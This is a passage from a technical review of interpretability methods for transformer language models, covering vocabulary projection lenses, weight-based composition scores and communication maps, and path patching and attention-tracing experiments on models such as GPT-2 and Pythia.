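In this case, projection gives a readable but wrong account of what the head does. That is arguably worse than noise, because people have no reason to check a plausible token further. But the evidence comes from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues didn't identify what uses L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it. They recommend combining attribution with experiments that change activations, and averaging it over prompts with different correct answers.

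Early writes may often change before they reach the output. In its GPT-2-sized model, *Through the Looking Glass* found that a write made before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the output, compared with up to eight tenths for a write in the last third of the model. Erasure could account for part of this loss, and so could later layers that convert the signal into another code.

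### Heads that fail a copying test

Merullo and colleagues tested attention heads in GPT-2 small by decoding each head's output into the vocabulary and checking whether the top token was the one the head attended to. The tokens matched 100% of the time for mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) and 0% of the time for head 8.3 and the inhibition heads.

The inhibition heads still affect what the model does. In the John-and-Mary task, head 9.9 normally attends more to "Mary" than to "John". Each inhibition head has one singular component whose weights best match head 9.9. Removing that component from a single inhibition head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for "Mary" by 7 to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect.

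The case for head 8.3 is weaker. Its weights strongly match the QK matrix of head 9.9, and its attention pattern is sensible. Given "I see the pork", it attends to "pork" much more from "eating" than from "drinking". Merullo and colleagues suggest that it directs head 9.9's attention to words that would fit next. But removing its main component changed head 9.9's preference in the John-and-Mary task by less than 0.01. Adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the stream moved head 9.9's attention in the expected direction only slightly on average, and the effect was inconsistent across texts. Merullo and colleagues mention multi-token phrases as one possible reason, since head 8.3 attends to the last token of a phrase, while a head that copies the phrase would have to start with the first.

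The test counts only exact matches, so a head can score 0% and still have readable output. For example, a head that attended to "pork" and wrote "meat" would fail, even though its list of projected tokens would be clear. The result shows that neither head 8.3 nor the inhibition heads copy the tokens they attend to, and that a component can fail this test and still matter.

### Where projection works

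Vocabulary projection has worked well enough that it is still sensible to try first. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) argued in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that all of a transformer's weights can be interpreted in terms of tokens. If the rows of a matrix $E$ are the token embeddings, then $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$ is a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token, and similar products translate the OV and MLP matrices. For their best evidence, they used the shared vocabulary to translate the weights of a fine-tuned classifier into a different pretrained model, which gave them a classifier without further training. This result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of token lists, and the method would not work if the token coordinates had nothing to do with how the models compute.

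*The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* (Millidge and Black, 2022) projected singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's OV and MLP matrices onto the vocabulary, and many of the resulting token lists had an obvious theme. Because related tokens have similar vectors, a themed list is convincing only if random directions produce clear themes much less often.

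*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head whose attention works in token space, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which makes the model less likely to repeat a word from the context. When earlier layers raise a token's logit, the same write also serves as the head's query for that token, because the query reads it from roughly the same direction as $W_U$. The head's key identifies earlier occurrences of the token, and its output lowers the token's logit. This account explained about 77% of the head's effect on the model.

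The layer at which a signal is projected affects how readable the result is. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a direction that makes reasoning models better at noticing errors in a solution. When this direction is projected onto the vocabulary at layer 29 of Qwen3-4B and layer 57 of a 32-billion-parameter R1 model, the top-ranked tokens include "Wait", "Nope" and several Chinese expressions for "but". Both layers are late in their models, so few components remain that could convert the signal into something else.

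### Does the tuned lens help?

The tuned lens translates each layer's code before the unembedding, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction at the same position. At "Dursley", this prediction depends mostly on what tends to follow "Dursley". The signal "the previous token was Mr" matters mainly for a prediction several sentences later, so a translation that discards it can fit almost as well.

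*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this limitation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model has to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". From 38% of the way through the layers, the tuned lens already had "red" as its top token, which crowded out "Mars". The lens did worst on prompts where the researchers read it at a full stop or a line break, recovering almost none of the concepts they were looking for. The next token at those positions has little to do with those concepts.

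In the first third of the layers, they found that the learned translation barely changed the stream. Nearly all of its difference from the logit lens came from a constant that it adds regardless of the input. This complicates a finding from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which used the tuned lens and found that very frequent tokens dominate the early layers. The paper interpreted this as a sign that models begin with statistical guesses. If the lens adds the same constant in the models tested there, those frequent tokens may come largely from the lens.

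In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), Nadaf tested whether a translation could make function vectors readable. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. Adding it to the stream can make the model perform the task with no examples. Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms and past tenses. Even vectors that produced the right answer over 90% of the time projected to incoherent tokens. This fits the idea that function vectors carry an instruction ("give the opposite") rather than an answer, although each one combines writes from many components.

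Nadaf then looked at cases where a function vector worked but the logit lens could not find the answer in the unsteered model at any layer. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps. This result is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that a difference in code doesn't explain the gaps, because this lens only rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, so it cannot undo a rotation, which mixes coordinates. A more flexible decoder, a small neural network, found the answer in five of the ten cases on which Nadaf tried it. In the other five, the unsteered stream may not contain the answer, since nothing has yet specified the task.

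### Directions that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative that looks for the directions a model can turn into words at some point, now or later. They call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. For each layer, they averaged its effect on the final stream at the same position and all later ones, over a thousand texts:

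$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ then corresponds to one token and gives the direction that, on average across contexts, most increases the model's tendency to say that token. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered the concept more reliably than either of the other two lenses. The logit lens did nearly as well on some sets and was often useful in later layers.

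The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of these directions can reach every point in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count as "verbalizable" only the part that a few directions, usually up to 25, can account for at once. They call this part the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never explained more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. When the researchers averaged the model's activations on requests such as "Tell me about" a certain concept, only 6 to 7% of the resulting vector's variance was in the J-space.

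This small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped one concept for another. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remaining 93% or so.

The model uses the rest of the stream for other tasks. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while researchers replaced the verbalizable direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

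A closer example comes from an experiment in which the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. The model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count directly, the model answered "46", number tokens appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer to "65". The model evidently holds the count in a form that later components can use but the lens cannot read, and it produces a verbal version when asked for it.

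At least 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, but variance isn't a measure of information, so this doesn't mean that nine tenths of a model's signals are illegible. The lens has one direction per token, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name, such as "photosynthesis". In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing verbalizable or contain something the lens fails to read. They also worked mainly on Anthropic's own models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides some confirmation from 19 other models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's direction halfway through the layers made that word the top candidate for at least 92% of the words tested. This supports the claim that the directions promote the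 right words, but it doesn't test what the rest of the stream does.

The Jacobian lens should also have trouble with routing signals, because it averages over texts. A signal meaning "do not copy the first name" lowers the logit of "John" in one text and the logit of "Mary" in another, so its average effect on either name is close to zero. Similarly, what a previous-token signal promotes depends on which word follows. Consistent with this, the lens worked about as well when Gurnee and colleagues held attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobians, which suggests that effects on where later heads attend contribute little to it.

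### What an unreadable list is evidence for

If projecting a signal through $W_U$ returns unrelated tokens, and projecting random vectors gives similar lists, one can conclude that no small group of tokens stands out in the signal's projection. The component may still be important, and its signal may still encode a token's identity or influence the output by another route. Further measurements can narrow down the reason for the noise, and several reasons can apply to the same write.

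| Possible reason for the list | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The signal names a token in another code | A translation fitted to that layer, or the later head's own weights, recovers the token on new texts |
| $W_U$ has little gain there | The write changes the logits much less than a random vector of equal length does |
| Many logits move together | The average logit shifts far more than the logits differ from one another |
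| Later components erase the write | The projection ratio falls towards zero before the output |
| No component uses the write | Changing it affects neither later attention nor the output, on any kind of text |

The last possibility is the hardest to establish because a signal may have an effect only in certain texts. The previous-token signal at "Dursley", for example, has no effect if "Mr" never appears again.

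## How can these channels be found in the weights?

When $W_U$ doesn't read a signal, we can compare the matrix that writes it with one that might read it, such as a later head's QK matrix. Both matrices are the same for every input, so the comparison needs no prompts, and a program can repeat it for every pair of components in a model.

### A score for one writer and one reader

Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score for this purpose. Let $W$ be the writer's matrix, which for an attention head is $W_{OV}$, and let $R$ be the matrix through which the reader takes its input. The score is

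$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $R$ is the reader's $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, the transpose $W_{QK}^\top$ for Q-composition, and the reader's $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. Wang renames the score the coupling coefficient and also applies it to other components, with $R = W_U$ for the unembedding and a single direction for an MLP neuron.

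In the four-dimensional A B A example, the score picks out the right channel. The previous-token head's OV matrix and the induction head's QK matrix are

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each of these has two entries equal to 1 and so has norm $\sqrt 2$, which gives $C = \sqrt2/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2) \approx 0.71$. If we use $W_{QK}^\top$ or $W_U$ as the reader instead, the product is zero. We can therefore tell from the weights alone that the write can enter the induction head's keys but not its queries, and that it can't affect the logits directly.

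To see what $C$ measures in a larger model, take the singular value decompositions of both matrices. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared strength that belongs to its input direction $k$, let $q_\ell$ be the same share for the writer's output direction $\ell$, and let $\theta_{k\ell}$ be the angle between the two directions. Then, as Wang proves,

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

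The shares on each side add up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high only when the writer's strong directions line up with the reader's. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and the two coincide.

As with token vectors, the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$ in $d$ dimensions. A weighted average of such terms has the same mean, so $\mathbb{E}[C^2] = 1/d$ exactly, whatever the strengths. In GPT-2 small, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. The spread around this value depends on the strengths, and Wang derives an exact formula for it, so each score can be expressed in standard deviations above or below chance.

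### Why whole heads gave noisy scores

The score helped Elhage and colleagues find the induction circuit in a two-layer model. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher with each other than with random heads. They also cite Singh and others, who found in 2024 that the score was extremely noisy in larger models.

One likely reason is dilution. If $C_\ell$ is the score of the writer's singular component $\ell$ alone with the whole reader, the formula above becomes

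$$C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2$$

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components. If one of them has 1/64 of the head's squared strength and a score of 0.3, and the rest are at chance, the score for the whole head is about 0.052 instead of 0.036. Ordinary differences between trained heads could hide this rise.

Merullo and colleagues therefore score the components separately:

1. Split the writer's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one pieces.
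2. Compute the composition score of each piece with the later head's QK matrix, or with its OV matrix for V-composition.
3. Look for a piece that scores far above the others from the same head.
4. Set the strength of that piece to zero, run the model, and check whether the later head behaves differently.

In inhibition head 8.6, one component's score against mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the head's components. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. For V-composition, two components of head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, stood out in the same way against the inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens with some repeats inserted, the directions of these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

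The method can also search for a component's partners. Merullo and colleagues scored a single component of inhibition head 7.9 against the other heads, and many members of the known John-and-Mary circuit visibly stood out. A search for heads that write into head 9.9's queries found four that earlier studies of the circuit had not linked to it. Head 8.3 scored highest, but its main component hardly matters on the John-and-Mary task, so the strongest match in the weights was not the most important connection for that task.

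K-composition was the exception. When they scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 against induction head 5.5, none stood out.

### A map of every pair

Wang's *Communication Map* (August 2026) again uses whole matrices, but scores every possible pair of components in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding can connect in 18 ways, which gives about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B, the largest of the seven.

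Multiplying full-size matrices for every pair of heads would be slow, but each head matrix is a product of two much thinner ones, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$. For K-composition, the squared norm of the product is

$$\lVert RW\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(X^\top (W_Q^\top W_Q)\, X\, (W_V^\top W_V)\right), \qquad X = W_K^\top W_O$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the reader and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the writer. Each factor inside the trace is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small. With this shortcut, the full map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

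Few pairs of heads turned out to be near chance. The shares for GPT-2 small are typical of the direction of the results:

| Connection | At least 2 standard deviations above chance | At least 2 below |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% | 34% |
| Q-composition | 61% | 27% |
| V-composition | 25% | 65% |

Wang calls a head pair far below chance "avoidant" because the writer's directions are closer to perpendicular to the reader's than random directions would be. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of head pairs were far above or below chance, depending on the model. It is an open question why V-composition has so many avoidant pairs.

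This structure comes from training. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% of pairs were that far above chance, and 2–3% were that far below. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of K-composition pairs and 73% of Q-composition pairs in Pythia-160M were above chance, and essentially none were below. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing, reaching 27% of K-composition pairs and 63% of V-composition pairs by the end of training. The order was the same in Pythia-2.8B.

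To decide which heads are connected, Wang compares each head pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. Comparing with random directions is too weak a test for trained weights, since nearly half the head pairs in GPT-2 small score above chance. Of the 28,512 candidate connections between heads in that model, 1,051 pass Wang's stricter test. It links about 6% of head pairs in adjacent layers and 12–14% of those ten or eleven layers apart, which fits the idea that information written to the residual stream can stay there until a much later layer reads it.

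Because the map includes $W_U$, it also suggests where vocabulary projection might work. Heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small couple strongly to the unembedding and to heads in the last two layers, but only weakly to those in layers 1 to 7. In layers 7 to 11, some couplings to $W_U$ are above chance and others below, so a head late in the model doesn't necessarily write where $W_U$ reads.

There is some evidence that neurons with matching weights also have correlated activations on real text. Each neuron reads one direction and writes another, so the score for two neurons is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. GPT-2 small has 2,066 neuron pairs that score at least 0.5, where chance predicts none. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. A correlation doesn't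 show that one neuron drives the other, but it makes it unlikely that the matches play no role when the model runs.

### Two results on the same previous-token head

To test whether the map contains the induction circuit, Wang identified five induction heads in GPT-2 small from their attention on repeated random tokens. Head 4.11 was the strongest K-composition writer for all five, including head 5.5, even though Merullo and colleagues found no outlier in the pair of 4.11 and 5.5.

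The results are compatible because Merullo and colleagues compared the components of head 4.11 with one another, whereas Wang compared head 4.11 with other heads. An idealised calculation shows how the width of a channel affects each comparison. Suppose a writer and a reader each use 64 directions of almost equal strength in a 768-dimensional stream, and any direction they share is one of the writer's singular components. The expected scores are roughly:

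| What the two heads share | Score for the whole writer | Its highest component | Its typical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond chance | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| One direction | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| All 64 directions | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A one-direction channel hardly changes the whole head's score but produces an obvious outlier among the components. With a 64-direction channel, the whole head scores more than three times chance, but no component stands out because they all score well.

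Head 4.11 is plausibly closer to the last row, since a previous-token signal probably needs many dimensions, like the 50 that Song and colleagues used for their bridge in GPT-2. Neither paper tests this explanation. A simple test would count how many of head 4.11's components score well above chance with head 5.5, instead of looking only for the highest score.

### What happens when the mapped heads are frozen

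Wang tested the map on one ability, copying from context. Each prompt has 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The "induction gain" is how much lower the model's loss is on the repeat than on the first copy, and is 12.4 nats in GPT-2 small.

A clustering algorithm divided the head-to-head map into five groups, one of which, with 30 heads, contained all the induction heads. Wang replaced what each head in this group gathers through attention with a constant average, so that it wrote the same output whatever the input. This removed 94.7% of the induction gain. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

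That contrast is less impressive than it looks, since the group was bound to matter once it included the induction heads. Freezing smaller parts of it is more informative:

| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Induction gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| The induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the rest | 25 | 72.9% |
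| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% |

Head 4.11 has the best-matched weights of any writer into the induction heads' keys, yet the model copies almost as well without it. The 24 other heads don't look important either, and freezing one of their random control sets did more damage than freezing them (36.1%). But freezing head 4.11 together with those 24 removes nearly three quarters of the gain. This suggests that some of the 24 can supply a previous-token signal when head 4.11 doesn't. The experiment doesn't prove this, because freezing a whole head stops its signals to all its readers at once.

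The contrast with random sets was equally clear in GPT-2 medium, where freezing the group removed 93.4% of the gain and freezing random sets removed 2.0%. The results from the other models are harder to interpret. In GPT-Neo, freezing random sets removed between 64% and 97% of the gain, so its result is barely evidence. In GPT-2 large, freezing the group's 184 heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, the group had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many to find a separate control set with the same number in each layer.

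Freezing neurons gave a smaller but cleaner result. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly they couple to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 had little effect, but freezing the top 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons) removed 19.5% of the gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers.

### Deleting two directions from the stream

In another experiment, Wang used the map to pick directions that many components share. Wang added up how strongly each direction couples to all the heads' query, key, value and output matrices, and to the embedding and unembedding matrices. Wang chose two of the ten directions with the highest totals, taking those with the strongest coupling to position relative to their coupling to tokens. Wang reasoned that an induction circuit depends on positional signals, while deleting directions that carry token content would harm every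 kind of prediction.

Removing these two directions before every layer and before the unembedding eliminated 82–96% of the induction gain in six models, while removing two random directions eliminated at most 3%. Wang excluded GPT-Neo because removing random directions from that model eliminated 60–98% of the gain.

The deletion also damages much else in the model. Loss on ordinary text rose by between 1.3 and 9.7 nats, and by at least 8.1 nats in all three Pythia models. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so after the deletion the Pythia models did little better than guessing, if at all. Their failure to copy is therefore very weak evidence about a copying channel. GPT-2 small is a more convincing case, because the deletion removed 92.3% of the gain while raising loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. Even there, the deletion may not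 act on the channel into the induction heads. GPT-2's previous-token heads need positional information to attend one step back, so removing positional directions could prevent them from producing their signal.

The weights also have no clear advantage over activations for finding such directions. In GPT-2 medium and large, deleting the two directions along which activations vary most on ordinary text destroyed slightly more of the induction gain than deleting Wang's pair, but also did more damage to ordinary prediction. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of positional variation destroyed slightly more of the gain than deleting Wang's pair and did less damage to ordinary prediction.

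For the Pythia models, Wang selected the two directions using activations as well as weights. Rotary models have no matrix of position vectors, so Wang estimated one by feeding each model 32 sequences of random tokens and averaging the middle-layer activations at each position. When Wang ignored position in Pythia-160M and deleted the two directions with the highest total coupling, only 46% of the gain disappeared, compared with 95.8% for the selected pair.

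### Counting shared dimensions

Because the composition score weights directions by strength, a few strong ones can dominate it. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore strength altogether. They take the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to and the 64-dimensional subspace that a later head reads through its queries, keys or values, and measure how far the two overlap:

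$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ do the same for the other. The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second, $\theta_2$, is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the subspaces have exactly $n$ directions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals $n$. For two random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the kernel averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

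In the idealised example above, sharing one direction raises the kernel from 5.3 to only about 6.2, while sharing all 64 raises it to 64. The kernel should therefore be good at detecting wide channels like the previous-token one. In a two-layer attention-only model, it was high for the links from both main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the composition score was high for only one of those links. In GPT-2 small, the strongest overlaps on the key side included links from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. The two measures agree on head 4.11, even though they treat strength in opposite ways.

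The kernel also gave a high value to inhibition head 8.10 and mover head 9.6. That would be surprising if they shared only a one-direction inhibition signal, so they may have more in common.

On most pairs the two measures agree fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which a researcher would investigate first, the correlation drops to between −0.25 and 0.19. The composition score also tends to favour heads many layers apart, so the long-range pattern in Wang's map may depend partly on the choice of score.

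To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all head pairs and checked whether the heads near the top belonged to groups with known roles, mostly from the John-and-Mary circuit. They summarised the results with a standard measure of precision and recall on which 1 is perfect. The kernel did better than the composition score in all three models they tried:

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
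|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.251 | 0.190 |

This is indirect evidence, because a pair gets credit for containing known heads even if nobody has shown that the two communicate. For V-composition in GPT-2 small, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity did better than the kernel. The kernel also missed some known links into the inhibition heads.

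Head 4.7, which mostly attends to its own position, was one of the strongest writers into later heads. A head like this could relay what earlier heads wrote at that position, perhaps in a form that later heads read more easily. It could also be mostly redundant, since the original writes are still in the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave this open.

### When a signal is spread over several heads

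All these scores treat a single head as the right unit for a writer. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and splits each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which singular value decomposition doesn't allow because its directions must be perpendicular. The method optimises the pieces on training text so that only a few matter for any given input, and so that removing any combination of the others, even the most harmful one, barely changes the output.

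In layer 1, researchers found a piece of the query weights and a piece of the key weights that together produce attention to recent tokens. The query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, and both span several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Even the layer's clear previous-token head puts only about 60% of its attention on the preceding token.

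Bushnaq and colleagues then compared the subspaces that the heads in this layer read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. This suggests that the heads carry different information from recent tokens and write it to mostly separate parts of the stream, although Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence weak.

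If Bushnaq and colleagues are right, scoring one previous-token head against one induction head captures only part of what passes between the layers. This could also help explain why a model loses so little when one such head stops working. The result fits less well with the shared bridge that Song and colleagues describe, in which the previous-token heads write to one common subspace. I wouldn't treat it as a refutation, because the two studies used different models and several of the heads that Bushnaq and colleagues compared show the behaviour only weakly. Their analysis also covers only the writes and doesn't identify which later heads read them.

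### From a possible channel to a real one

All these scores describe what the weights allow. A later attention head may have a direction that perfectly matches what an earlier component can write, but never use it. This can happen because the earlier component's inputs on real text never make it write that signal, or because other terms in the attention score are much larger.

How the weights are prepared also matters. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that standard preprocessing changes composition scores substantially, and their kernel analysis doesn't account for normalisation. Wang folds the normalisation into the reading matrices. This leaves a scaling factor at each position, but that factor doesn't change which writer matches a reader best.

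Rotary position embedding is a bigger obstacle for Q- and K-composition. For two positions $\tau$ tokens apart, the attention score uses

$$W_{QK,\tau} = W_Q\, R_\tau\, W_K^\top$$

where the rotation $R_\tau$ changes with the distance, so there is no single QK matrix to put into the formula unless one rotates the stream vectors first, as Franco and colleagues do. Merullo and colleagues considered this a barrier to scoring query and key composition in such models. V-composition doesn't involve the rotation, and in Pythia-160M they could still show that an induction head couples strongly to one component of an inhibition head. Wang's formula has no rotation in it, so for Pythia its query and key scores strictly describe a token attending to itself, the one case where $\tau = 0$. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the rotation and calculate the interaction for each distance separately. That is how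 they could see that their previous-token pair is strong at short distances and weak or even negative further away.

In newer models, several heads often share the same key and value weights to save memory and time. These heads get identical scores when the calculation uses only the shared weights, as Yamagiwa and colleagues saw in Qwen2-0.5B, so we can't tell from those weights which head uses the signal.

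## How can these channels be found by running the model and intervening?

We have to run the model to find out whether two components with matching weights communicate on a particular text, and we have to change the signal to find out whether it matters. The change must be narrow, because a single write can reach dozens of later heads as well as the output.

### Changing a write for one reader only

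Path patching makes a change of this kind. It uses two texts that differ in one respect, such as a name, and swaps one writer's contribution between them at the input of one reader:

1. Run the model on both texts and store what every component writes.
2. Return to the first text. In the stream vectors from which the reader computes its keys, subtract the writer's contribution and add its contribution from the second text. All other components still get the original stream.
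3. Recompute the reader's attention and compare it with the original.

If $w_j$ and $w'_j$ are the writer's contributions at position $j$ on the two texts, and normalisation stays fixed, the reader's score changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(w'_j - w_j)$$

Making the same swap in the input to the queries tests Q-composition, and in the input to the values it tests V-composition.

$W_U$ doesn't appear in this formula, so the experiment works the same way whether the write projects to a sensible word, to unrelated tokens or to zero. In the A B A example, the second text can be B B A. The first head then writes "the previous token was B" at position 2 instead of "the previous token was A". Swapping that write into the second head's keys lowers that head's attention to position 2 from 99% (with the sharper QK matrix) to 33%, and the prediction changes from B to A. The write projects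 to zero before and after the swap.

Researchers can measure the reader's attention using only the stored vectors, but to measure how the new attention affects the answer, they must run the rest of the model again for each of the many possible connections. They therefore tend to start from a head that affects the answer and work backwards.

The result also depends on the second text. If the writer sends the same signal on both texts, swapping its contributions changes nothing, and the connection looks unimportant. Franco and Crovella (2024) add in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that patching can miss alternative pathways and that later components may compensate for the change. Both problems would make a working channel look weaker than it is.

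### A few terms make up the score

Franco and Crovella wanted to trace connections from a single run, with no second text. Nearly all earlier heads write at least a little into the directions a given head reads, so listing the heads that do so doesn't show which writes matter. To identify those, they split each attention score into 64 terms $\sigma_k\,(x_i^\top a_k)(b_k^\top x_j)$, one for each singular component of the reading head's QK matrix.

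GPT-2 also adds constants, called biases, to its queries and keys. Franco and Crovella include them by appending a 1 to every stream vector and an extra row and column to the QK matrix.

Some of the 64 terms are positive and some are negative. The rule treats the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. If the terms were 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would sum to −1 and count as noise. The signal would be 10 and 6, which sum to 16, close to the full score of 15.

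On 256 prompts for the John-and-Mary task, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The counts were also small on ordinary text, so they don't seem to be due to the choice of prompts. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six terms when it attended strongly to a token. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used many, as expected of a head that compares whole token identities. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one, so attending one position back apparently requires only a single direction, although the signal this head then writes plausibly requires dozens.

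The selected terms can then be used to find the earlier heads that wrote the signal. When a head puts more than half its attention on one token, the method measures how strongly each earlier head writes along the selected directions, at the attending position for the query and at the attended position for the key. It keeps the smallest group of earlier heads that accounts for 70% of the total contribution, and repeats the procedure for each of them. For mover head 9.9, a trace using all 64 terms was too noisy to show the known connections. With only the selected terms, inhibition heads 8.6, 7.3 and 7.9 stood out.

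The researchers filtered the full trace to its most frequent connections. Of the heads that remained, 52% belonged to the circuit that Kevin Wang and others described in the original study of the task, and these made up 69% of that circuit's heads. The other heads in the trace could be mistakes, or they could be heads that the original study missed. One of them, head 2.8, attends to the verb of giving and writes into heads 4.11 and 8.6.

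Franco and Crovella checked individual connections by taking the part of a writer's output that lies along the selected directions and either subtracting it from the stream or adding it a second time. Their local interventions changed only what one reader received, as path patching does, while their global interventions changed the writer's output, so every later component could respond.

Almost all the tested connections lowered the model's preference for the right name when subtracted and raised it when added again. These effects were compared with those of changes along an equal number of the reader's other singular directions. The local interventions were tiny, typically leaving a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the old and new stream vectors.

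Removing all the traced signals from heads 0.9 and 0.11 had a large effect when done globally and a smaller one when done only at the components that read them. Franco and Crovella interpret this as a sign of redundant paths. In some other cases the local change had the larger effect, perhaps because components between the writer and reader partly undo a global change.

Merullo and colleagues picked one or two singular components by hand, mostly by comparing weights. Franco and Crovella's rule picks them automatically for each input, which matters because the relevant components change with the input. But Franco and Crovella think their rule may be too permissive, and their traces leave out MLPs.

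### From large terms to causes of attention

A large term in a score doesn't necessarily cause a head to attend to a token. If the same term raises the scores of all the other tokens equally, softmax cancels it. In their next paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella therefore aimed to find a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending to the token. The method is called ACC, for attention-causal communication.

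ACC approximated attention with a quantity called relative attention, the score of one token minus the average score of the others:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{n \ne j} s_{in}$$

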